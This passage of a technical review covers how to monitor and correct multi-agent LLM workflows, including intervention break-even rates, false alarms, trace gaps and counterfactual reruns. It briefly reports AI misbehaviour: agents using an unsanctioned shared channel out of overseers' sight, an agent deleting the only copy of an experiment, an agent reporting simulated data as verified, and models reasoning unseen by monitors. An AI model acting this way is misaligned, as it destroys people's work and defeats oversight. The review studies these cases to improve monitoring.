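| Retry with the evaluator's verdict | 48 | 17 |
| Reflexion | 55 | 22 |
| AgentTether, guidance only | 74 | 39 |
| AgentTether, guidance and monitoring | 85 | 49 |

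Reflexion repaired only two more tasks than retrying without feedback, and no more in banking. This result, from a capable 2026 model, fits the earlier doubts about self-correction. Outside diagnosis helped much more. Of the banking tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed, guidance alone repaired 60.5%, while retrying without feedback repaired 17.4%. Adding monitoring to the guidance raised the repair rate to 65.1%.

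It is less clear that AgentTether finds the exact source of a failure. In the banking runs, the unit it ranked most suspicious was typically 5.5 units from the first required action that the agent got wrong, compared with 6.0 for a simple rule that favours the end of the run. But the larger suspicious region included the right unit in 72% of cases, which may give the diagnosing model enough information. Without the detector trained on successful runs, the otherwise complete system repaired only 57 of the 123 tasks.

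The paper describes AgentTether as needing no correct answers or tests, but in the experiments an evaluator identified the failed runs, and attempts stopped as soon as one succeeded. Huang and colleagues criticised this kind of help in Reflexion. All five methods had it, so the comparison between them is still fair, but a company whose agent confidently reports the wrong fare wouldn't know to try again. Outside a simulation, repeating a whole task also risks a second payment.

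Monitoring during new attempts had mixed effects. In banking, it rescued 13 tasks that guidance alone had not repaired, but lost three that guidance alone had repaired. In the airline tasks, it rescued two and lost two. The three lost banking tasks averaged 29.3 interventions each, compared with 11.3 for the 13 rescued ones. Zhao and colleagues found that when reminders kept appearing around an action the task required, the agent sometimes made a new plan instead of taking that action.

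## When intervention makes a run worse

Suppose the Searcher reads the airline's page correctly and reports a fare of 280 euros, but a monitor flags the message. The harness makes the Searcher try again, and this time it misreads the page. The run would have succeeded without the retry. A monitor can be right most of the time and still lower a workflow's success rate if its corrections break more runs than they rescue.

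### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a simple rule for when intervention pays. A developer runs the same tasks with and without the intervention. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without it. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of the original successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

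$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

If an intervention rescues 40% of the runs that would have failed ($r = 0.4$) and breaks 10% of those that would have succeeded ($d = 0.1$), it raises the success rate only when the agent fails more than 20% of the time without it. If the agent fails 10% of the time, the intervention rescues 4 runs in 100 and breaks 9, so the success rate drops by 5 points. If the agent fails half the time, it rescues 20 and breaks 5, a gain of 15 points.

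### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict at each step whether a run would fail, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. They then used it to interrupt three agents up to three times per run. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both methods with raw and recalibrated probabilities, making four versions for each agent.

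| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic | Change with critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
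| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

The critic never helped on HotPotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, or on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. It helped slightly on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agents nearly always failed.

Every HotPotQA run that the critic broke was one the agent would otherwise have solved in its first two steps. In one run, the question was which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the answer at once, but the critic interrupted it. Qwen then began to search, which triggered another interruption, and it used up its steps without giving the answer. MiniMax ended 46.1% of its HotPotQA runs without an answer when the critic was active, compared with 3.3% when it was not.

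The researchers therefore recommend never intervening in the first two steps, but whether this helps probably depends on the task. Qwen scored 53% on HotPotQA when the critic could roll back only after step 5, slightly better than the 51% it scored when the critic could act at any time. On ALFWorld, the same restriction lowered Qwen's score from 7.9% to 4.3%, which is worse than having no critic.

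Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how an agent reacts to being interrupted. MiniMax did react much worse than GLM, and Qwen's success rate was almost as high when it was interrupted at random (49%) as when the critic interrupted it equally often (51%). But an AUROC of 0.94 doesn't measure how often a critic raises false alarms at the threshold in use. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen solved 58 without the critic, yet the critic intervened at least three times on 78. It must therefore have intervened that often on at least 36 of the tasks Qwen could solve alone. With perfect predictions, the recalibrated rollback version would have raised Qwen's success rate by 7.7 points instead of lowering it by 2.3, so false alarms caused much of the harm.

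### Measuring the rates in a pilot

The rule is arithmetic, so it always holds for the runs that supplied $r$ and $d$. It becomes useful when a developer measures those rates in a small pilot and uses them to predict later results. Vasudev and colleagues suggest running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, then deploying it only if $p$ exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

The ALFWorld pilot covered 50 tasks, and Qwen failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs (the recovery rate) and broke about 56% of runs that would have succeeded (the disruption rate). At those rates, it helps only if more than 82% of runs would fail without it. The pilot therefore predicted a gain, and the full test found one. But the percentages fit 16 rescued and 9 broken runs out of 150, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A pilot of this size can detect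 a loss as large as MiniMax's 26-point drop, but it can't reliably confirm a gain of two or three points.

Some of the changes would also have happened without any intervention, because an agent doesn't always get the same result twice. On HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate would rise from 57% to 68% if somebody always picked the better of two ordinary runs. This implies that two ordinary runs get different results on about 22 tasks in 100, with each run succeeding on about 11 that the other fails. In the pass through 100 tasks described above, the critic apparently broke 11 runs and rescued 7, but simply repeating the tasks without the critic would have turned about as many successes into failures. The net change is still a fair estimate of the intervention's effect, but the separate rates of broken and rescued runs also include random variation.

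Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, avoid this problem by copying a run at the moment of decision. One copy continues untouched and the other receives the intervention, with the model's randomness switched off in both. They tested a Qwen3-14B agent in ALFWorld, where the intervention made it look at its surroundings again. Of 93 tasks that the agent would have completed without intervention, it failed six after the unnecessary look. Asking the agent to replan was worse and lowered its success rate by about 15 points on a similar set of tasks.

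After researchers showed an agent an observation that was two steps out of date, having it look again rescued 17 of 106 runs and broke 10. In a separate test with outdated observations, looking again rescued ten runs, and eight of those still succeeded when the harness hid the new observation, so new information wasn't the only reason for the rescues. Any extra action may be enough to change what an agent does next, which can rescue a stuck run or break one that would have succeeded.

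### Small false alarm rates add up

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to interrupt a sound run. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, the share of 50-step sound runs that it flags at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

If interruptions then break a quarter of the flagged runs, the disruption rate is about 10%, as in the worked example. To flag only 5% of sound runs, the monitor could be wrong on no more than 0.1% of steps. False alarms do less harm if they cluster in a few runs, but a developer can't assume they will.

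It is safer to set the threshold for whole runs, as Dubey did. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this by recording the highest score that each successful run reaches and setting the threshold near the top of those values. Being 95% confident that the monitor will flag at most 5% of successful runs takes at least 59 successful runs for calibration. For the score itself, they use a ratio that gathers evidence over the run:

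$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}$$

Here $S_1$ to $S_t$ are the monitor's scores so far, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the likelihoods of that sequence in failed and successful runs, respectively. The guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. It limits how many sound runs the monitor interrupts, but not how many of those runs then fail.

The choice of detector also mattered in the tests of MASC's correction on school mathematics (GSM8K). Besides MASC and the language-model judge, Shen and colleagues tried two trained classifiers, and averaged the results over three workflow layouts:

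| Detector | AUROC on Who&When (hand-crafted / algorithm-generated) | Change in GSM8K accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each step | 50.7% / 30.4% | −0.86 |
| Classifier built on a large language model | 65.8% / 65.4% | −0.85 |
| Classifier built on the small text encoder BERT | 72.9% / 67.2% | +0.49 |
| MASC | 77.8% / 75.6% | +2.46 |

Without correction, the workflows already solved 87.1% of the problems. At that level, correction breaks even only if the recovery rate is almost seven times the disruption rate, so it isn't surprising that the weaker detectors did harm. Changes of less than a point may be noise, but the ranking gives some reason to think that detection accuracy matters. It also shows the value of AgentForesight-7B flagging only 2.4% of safe runs.

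The safety reviewer that Zhuang and colleagues compared with AgentRewind did far more damage. The harness blocked an action if the reviewer labelled it unsafe or gave an unreadable reply. Some blocks were sensible, such as one that stopped an agent from overwriting a reference file it had been told to leave alone. But GPT-5.4's success rate on the engineering tasks fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 33.7% to 36.2%.

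A recovery rate of 39% and a disruption rate of 69% for both agents would reproduce these results. At those rates, intervention helps on balance only if an agent would otherwise fail more than 64% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini failed 66% of the time, and GPT-5.4 failed 38% of the time. The paper doesn't report which tasks changed, so the true rates may have differed between the agents, but GPT-5.4 had more successes for the reviewer to disrupt.

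### Errors that need no correction

Even a correct alarm can lead to a needless intervention, because agents make many mistakes that don't affect the result. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or more than seven per run. Leaving out the one critical error in each run, 331 remained:

| What happened to the error | Number | Share |
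|---|---|---|
| The agent later repaired it | 205 | 61.9% |
| It stayed but had no effect | 22 | 6.6% |
| It persisted to the end | 104 | 31.4% |

One agent counted four search results as two, but the error was harmless because no later decision used the count. These cases all came from failed runs. In a successful run, every error must have been repaired or done too little harm to spoil the result.

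TRAJDEBUG uses this distinction to diagnose failures. A language model looks for steps that contradict the task, an earlier result or themselves, and must quote both sides of each contradiction. The system then checks whether a later step fixed the error and whether the error had a lasting effect, such as an irreversible change or a repair that took up more than half the run. Only errors with such an effect can be labeled critical. TRAJDEBUG found the exact critical step in 34.1% of cases on average, compared with 25.7% when the same model just read the trace. However, it needs the whole run, while an online monitor has to predict whether the agent will fix an error.

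Waiting a few steps can show whether an agent will recover without help. When the agents studied by Duan and colleagues recovered on their own, half did so within two steps in desktop applications and within three on websites, although the slowest took 78. The researchers also built ReCoF, which predicts at the moment of an error whether the agent will recover. It flagged between 59% and 75% of the errors that agents never fixed, but about three in ten of its warnings were about errors that agents did fix. The researchers didn't test whether acting on the warnings would help.

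Xiao and colleagues built a policy that does act on its predictions. From the run so far, it estimates the chance of success if the agent continues, $p_0$, and if the agent looks again, $p_1$. It then scores the intervention as

$$(1-p_0)\,p_1 - \lambda\,p_0(1-p_1)$$

The first term is large when the agent is likely to fail alone and succeed with help, and the second when the reverse is true. Setting $\lambda$ to 2 makes possible harm count double. The policy also intervenes only when there are signs that the agent has received a faulty observation. Over 300 test runs, it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, turning 11 failures into successes and two successes into failures. It never interrupted the 75 runs with correct observations. A plain anomaly detector that intervened about as often turned six failures into successes and caused no new failures. The difference between the two methods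 could be due to chance, so it isn't yet clear that predicting outcomes works better than detecting faults cautiously.

### Several attempts instead of one corrected run

When the disruption rate exceeds the recovery rate, the threshold is above 50%, and Vasudev and colleagues recommend running the agent several times and choosing the best result. They compared the most that each approach could achieve on HotPotQA:

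| Agent | Intervening only in runs that would fail | Always choosing the better of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +7.7 | +11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | +4.7 | +6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | +4.0 | +11.0 |

Always choosing the better of two runs gives the same result as repeating only the runs that failed. A fresh start therefore rescued more failed runs than a correction partway through, at least with these simple interventions. More specific advice can work better than a fresh start. In Dubey's experiments, naming the failed check rescued far more runs than starting again.

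The gains for several attempts also assume a perfect judge. When two runs of the same task disagreed, the critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and only 2 of 8 for Qwen. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same weakness more broadly. More attempts steadily raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but every method of choosing among them has a lower success rate than that, and GPT-5 sometimes rejects a correct result. Training a model to choose helps a little. On research tasks with 16 attempts each, a trained selector in *TRACE* (2026) averaged 78.6%, about three points more than a majority vote.

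Repeating the entire travel workflow would buy several tickets. Reading a page has no lasting effect, so the harness could instead run the Searcher three times and pass on the fare that most runs return. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar compromise for agents that issue computer commands. At each turn the agent proposes several actions, and a second model chooses one before anything runs. This also filters out empty commands and endless loops. The method still relies on the second model's judgement at every turn, but a poor choice among reasonable actions may do less harm than telling a successful agent that it is wrong.

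### What it costs to check every step

Language-model judges are slow as well as fallible. *StateMirror* (2026) compares them with a program that checks a coding agent's tool calls against the actual workspace. The judges typically took 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action and used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The program took 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens. *MCAIR* (2026) reports faster judges, which took one to three seconds per judgement. A small detector that reads the model's internal activity took less than 0.2 milliseconds, but developers can use one only if they have access to the model's internals.

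Using the *StateMirror* times and assuming that each check wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, the main options for a 50-step run compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Time added | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge at every step | 12 to 15 minutes | 39% |
| Cheap check at every step | Less than 0.1 seconds | 39% |
| Judge at three risky steps | 44 to 53 seconds | 3% |

A lightweight monitor saves time, but its false alarms still add up. Checking only risky steps reduces both the delay and the false alarms, though it misses errors in other steps until they reach a risky one.

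False alarms also cost money, because the agent uses tokens to respond to them. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), agents with separate planning and verification stages used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without those stages, and some got caught in long loops of blocked and revised actions. With one small model, 5% of runs used more than 355,000 tokens each.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, which limits both checks and revisions. It checks only actions that change something, such as a booking, and decisions to give up or hand the customer to a person. The agent gets at most two chances to revise a change and one to revise a hand-off. After that, its next proposal goes ahead unchecked, which prevents endless loops but would be a poor rule for payments.

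On telephone-support tasks, JevAct raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts for all eight agents tested, by an average of 16.9 points. On airline tasks, that share rose for four agents and fell for two. The researchers had already switched off the hand-off check for the airline tasks because it flagged 26% of hand-offs in successful runs.

### Stronger agents and the threshold

A stronger agent fails less often, so a monitor that helped an older model can start to harm its replacement. At a failure rate of 5%, intervention improves results overall only if the recovery rate is more than 19 times the disruption rate. With a recovery rate of $r = 0.4$, it can break at most about 2% of sound runs before it does more harm than good.

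The two rates will probably change with the model as well. On Duan and colleagues' desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors without help, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. This leaves a monitor fewer errors to fix, and the remaining ones may be harder. But a stronger agent may also be better at ignoring mistaken warnings, which would lower the disruption rate. JevAct still helped a strong model on the telephone-support tasks, but by less. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. A team that changes models should therefore repeat the pilot.

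The rule also treats all runs as equally important. If rescuing a run is worth $k$ times as much as breaking one costs, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{d}{k\,r+d}$$

With $r = 0.4$, $d = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, it falls from 20% to 2.4%. Checking the fare just before the Booker pays can therefore be worthwhile even for a very reliable agent, because a false alarm may waste a minute while a missed error may cost 420 euros. A clumsy search does little harm, so a reliable agent is usually better left to correct it without intervention.

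## What observed traces show and what they leave out

A monitor can catch an error only if the error leaves some sign in the trace. The misread fare leaves one, because the Searcher's message contradicts the airline's result. Many failed runs contain a contradiction like this that no agent used. In other failed runs, the trace is consistent but wrong, so a better monitor reading the same trace wouldn't catch the error.

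### Evidence that no agent used

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, with 88 of the runs taken from Who&When. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each trace from start to end and filled in a 38-field form. The fields covered the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure, any evidence against it, and what the agents did in response.

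No human annotators repeated the labeling, so it is unclear how much people would agree with Claude's labels. As a partial check, the researchers compared Claude's starting points with the decisive steps that people had marked in the Who&When runs. The two matched in 40 runs, while Claude's was earlier in 37 and later in 11.

Errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Of these errors, 42% were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information, 26% were invented facts, and 11% were misread or dropped results, like the Searcher's. In the ten Who&When runs with a misread or dropped result, the error typically took 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for an invented fact.

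In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), the agents had the evidence but didn't act on it. Usually they never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the false state. The agents typically replanned their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem recurred.

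That last result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the runs. All 95 had failed, and the form required a fault whose effects reached the failure. If an agent had noticed and corrected its error, the run would probably have succeeded and not been in the sample. The zero therefore doesn't show that agents can't repair their errors, and Duan and colleagues found that they often do.

The 72% is more useful, since a monitor could have used that evidence. But Claude knew the runs had failed when it looked for errors in them. The study included no healthy runs, so it can't be used to estimate a monitor's false alarm rate, which depends on how often an equally suspicious reader would find apparent contradictions in healthy runs.

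Claude also judged which safeguards would have observed and reached each error:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 43% |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

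These figures are judgments, because nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. A judge with access to the evidence might have ignored it, as the agents did.

By the same kind of judgment, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. A restored agent would probably have repeated it, though a note about the failed attempt might have changed some of those outcomes. In 92 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the sample contains almost nothing like the Booker's payment.

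### Crashes that look like agents' mistakes

Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw hand-crafted Who&When runs end the same way. The orchestrator, which directs the other agents, made a routine call to its model to review progress, and the provider's content filter rejected the call. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 raw logs found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the 126 algorithm-generated ones. In 25 of the 26, the harness supplied the answer. This finding is more reliable than the others because it doesn't depend on Claude's reading of the traces.

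In 21 of those 25 runs, the Who&When label attributes the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browses the web. That agent may well have made a mistake. But labelling its step as the decisive error implies that correcting the step would have made the run succeed, and the filter might have ended the run anyway.

The crashed runs make the scores of every method tested on the hand-crafted part less reliable, including those of MASC and CORRECT. A method that tends to blame the web-browsing agent will look better than it is. Removing the crashed runs would leave only 32, so each remaining run would change a method's score by about three percentage points. Many of the published differences between methods are no larger than that.

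### Failures that end normally

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with people marking the first mistake in each. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a monitor that read only that step would have had no evidence of the failure.

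The labelling rules may exaggerate this a little. A step counted as wrong only if it led the task away from every path that could still solve it. Taken literally, this means a final step can't count as wrong if the task is already lost.

Unless the environment reported an error, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Feedback seems to explain much of the difference in results between kinds of work. Software agents overlooked the error in their own reasoning 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed the error but solved only 19% of their tasks.

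Language-model judges also did poorly at finding the first mistake, even when given the complete run. The best of six found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The six included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and newer models may do better. But in about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually with no single turning point, so a harness has no obvious earlier state to roll back to.

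Some successful runs also caused damage. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in all, and a keyword search missed 77% of them. A team that trains a monitor on every successful run will therefore include a few harmful ones as examples of normal behaviour.

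### When the fare site itself is wrong

Now suppose the fare site reports 240 euros for a ticket that costs 420. The Searcher passes on 240 correctly, and the checkout also shows 240, but the airline charges 420. An auditor that compares the message with the tool result finds a match. A check on totals also gets 240, and a statistical monitor registers an ordinary search followed by an ordinary payment.

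No monitor can detect such a price from the trace alone, as Dubey notes. The reason is simple. Let $h$ be the prefix before the payment and $f(h)$ the monitor's score, with an alarm above $\delta$. If a site that is wrong produces the same prefixes as a site that is right, then

$$P(f(h) > \delta \mid \text{fare wrong}) = P(f(h) > \delta \mid \text{fare right})$$

The monitor catches these errors exactly as often as it raises false alarms on the matching healthy runs, and its AUROC is 0.5. A larger model can't change this. It might know that 240 euros is suspiciously cheap for the route, but that knowledge comes from outside the trace, and real bargains look suspicious too.

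The harness has to get new evidence instead. It could look up the fare on a second site or ask the airline to hold the ticket at a confirmed price. A second site helps only if its prices don't come from the same faulty supplier.

### Several judges, one source

Adding judges can also make a check more reliable, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The vote is still wrong 10% of the time if all three make the same mistakes, so the extra judges add cost without reducing errors.

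In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) measured such shared mistakes by having twelve small language models approve or block payments. The models came from four families, and each of the three models in a family read a different record, such as the invoice, the company's own list of suppliers or the supplier's website. When false information in a record led models to approve a bad payment, it misled that record's readers in every family but did not affect models that read other records.

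If four models read the same false record, a vote can count that record four times. Zanolini's rule approved a payment only if the models in favour had read at least two different records. It was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

The two-record rule has limits. In a planned worst-case test, one correct payment could be left with approvals only from readers of a single record. Adding an ordinary program that compared the payment's details with the records solved this in the cases Zanolini measured. The study also used deliberately falsified records, and payments are unusually easy to check because independent records exist, whereas there are no such records for judging whether a market report is convincing.

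A judge from another model family could help with the misread fare, because it may read 420 where the Searcher read 240. It adds almost nothing when the fare site itself is faulty, because it reads the same page, so the harness needs a different source.

### Invented figures and natural failures

The Searcher can also make up the 240, perhaps because the fare search timed out. In that case the trace does contain a clue, since no tool result includes the figure, but the agent may behave just as it does when it reports a real price.

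This helps explain why Dubey's monitors did worse than guessing on failures that nobody had planted, some of which were invented counts. In a recorded run with a made-up figure, the echo-state monitor's cumulative sum stayed flat because the agent's wording, timing and actions were not unusual.

That test produced too few failures to support firm conclusions, so Dubey planned a larger one and decided in advance that it would need at least ten hallucinations. Another 55 runs produced only two. Across all 175 runs without planted failures, nine contained hallucinations, and the agent made up an input figure in only two of those nine. The monitor's ability to detect made-up figures that were not planted therefore remains almost untested.

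Provoking the agents produced more cases, and Dubey's fixed checks caught all 26 fabrications in that set by recomputing the totals. But only two of the runs were healthy, and the statistical monitor needs at least 15 healthy runs to establish a baseline. The two approaches therefore couldn't be compared on the kind of failure where the difference between them matters most.

A planted loop or tool error has a clear beginning and usually changes what the agent does, so a monitor may catch planted failures more often than natural ones. Testing this would require collecting many more natural failures.

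### Goals that drift slowly

A run can also go wrong without any one surprising step. Suppose the traveller wants the cheapest flight. The Searcher compares fares, then airports, then hotels near the airports, each step following naturally from the last, and ends up choosing a more expensive flight that suits a particular hotel.

In a simplified geometric example, each step's embedding is rotated 10 degrees from the previous one, always in the same direction. Neighbouring steps then have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a monitor that predicts each step from the one before detects little change. After nine turns, the embedding is 90 degrees from the first one, and the similarity between the two is zero.

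Comparing each step with the original request should therefore work better, but Dubey found that only a measure of the run's consistency with itself responded to slow drift, and weakly. Healthy work also moves away from the original wording. For example, the Writer's itinerary may have little in common with a request for a cheap fare.

There is little research on how agents' behaviour drifts within a run. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern. Only 14 focused on how behaviour holds up over time, compared with 105 on evaluating behaviour more generally. The category of 14 also includes changes caused by software updates, so even fewer may deal with drift within a run.

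### Events missing from the log

The misread fare is easy to catch because the harness saved the airline's result. If it had logged only the messages between agents, the 420 would be missing from the trace and the Searcher's mistake would be as hard to detect as the faulty website's. The text recorded for Dubey's first monitor also left out tool results. A later version added them, but very short results remained a problem because they contained too little text for the monitor to detect corruption.

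A log can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. During one food order, the log showed that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two. However carefully the participant read the log, they would have had to open the cart to find the mistake.

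The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. This small test suggests that a clearer account of a run can reassure people without making their judgments much more accurate.

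In a multi-agent workflow, the events missing from a trace may include messages between agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned shared channel in July 2026. A harness that uses logged messages to choose which agents to roll back can miss an agent that received the bad fare another way.

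### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Many auditors read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, but that reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what the model has worked out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

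One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

Much of the work in an ordinary workflow is simple enough for a capable agent to do without writing out its reasoning. A Searcher could add a baggage fee, convert a currency and reject a flight this way. If it converted the currency incorrectly, the trace would contain the original fare and the wrong total but not the faulty calculation. The harness could still recompute the total from the tool results, so the missing calculation is less of a problem for checks on actions and results than for auditors that look for a flaw in the agent's explanation.

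### Signals inside the model

Some monitors read the numbers a model computes internally instead of its text. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict an outcome from those numbers. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a run will fail. In TextCraft, a crafting game played through text, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two Qwen models after one round.

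The signal took longer to appear elsewhere. On the WebShop shopping tasks, the AUROC for the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. Early predictions for a small Llama model were close to chance.

A probe that predicts failure in the first round may be detecting task difficulty, since the agent has had little time to make a mistake. Such a prediction could justify abandoning the run to save money, but it wouldn't identify a step to correct. To separate task difficulty from mistakes made during the run, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* compares successful and failed runs of the same task. It also compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the number of tokens and turns so far, because long runs often fail.

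Probes might also help a judge model find the failing step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes probes trained on a judge model's internal activity as it reads a finished run. They test whether the failing step can be identified from that activity even when the judge's written answer doesn't identify it.

All these methods need access to the model's weights. A company that uses a model through a provider's service normally has only the text and tool calls. Dubey accepts that internal signals work better when they are available, but argues that the realistic alternative to monitoring the trace is often no monitoring at all. Even full access wouldn't reveal that the fare site is faulty, because neither the Searcher nor its monitor has evidence that the price is wrong.

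### What caused the failure

A complete and accurate trace still records only one course of events. Suppose the Searcher misreads the fare and the Booker pays too much. The misreading may have caused the overpayment, or the Booker may have been ignoring the price limit and would have paid 420 even if the Searcher had read the fare correctly. Both explanations fit the trace. Deciding between them requires rerunning the workflow from just before the Booker acts, with the fare corrected.

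Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about why an agent failed should normally rest on rerunning the agent with its history changed. Someone who labels a finished trace can't tell which errors caused the failure and which didn't.

Methods differ in how they change a step and how they measure the effect. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes replacing one step and rerunning the later ones. It treats the step as a cause if at least one replacement turns failure into success. When the steps can't be rerun, a model predicts the result, which brings back the problem reruns were meant to solve. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes having the same agent generate the step again and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts.

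Reruns need a control because an agent may succeed the second time by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, provide one by restoring the state before step $t$ and continuing the run five times with a corrected action $a'$ and five times with the agent's original action $a_t$. If $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, the effect of the correction is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

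One test used 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online shop. When runs were restarted at random steps and the agent's own action was repeated, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. At that rate, at least one of three attempts would succeed by chance 62% of the time. A rule that requires only one success could therefore wrongly identify many harmless steps as the cause of failure.

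In one run, an agent paid refunds for late deliveries but failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of 13 models proposed a better email, and with each of these emails at least four of five continuations succeeded. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised the last refund from 2.66 to 12.26 euros. All five continuations with that change failed, whereas three of five succeeded with the original refund. Someone who read only the trace might have thought the larger refund was a sensible correction.

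Rerunning also exposes a weakness in scoring diagnoses by their agreement with labels. Canale and Soulis report that on some existing benchmarks, always blaming the last step matches the label between 67% and 96% of the time. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step, the average effect of its corrections fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. A successful correction still doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original cause, since a later action can make up for an earlier mistake.

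### Making a rerun faithful

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from each state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

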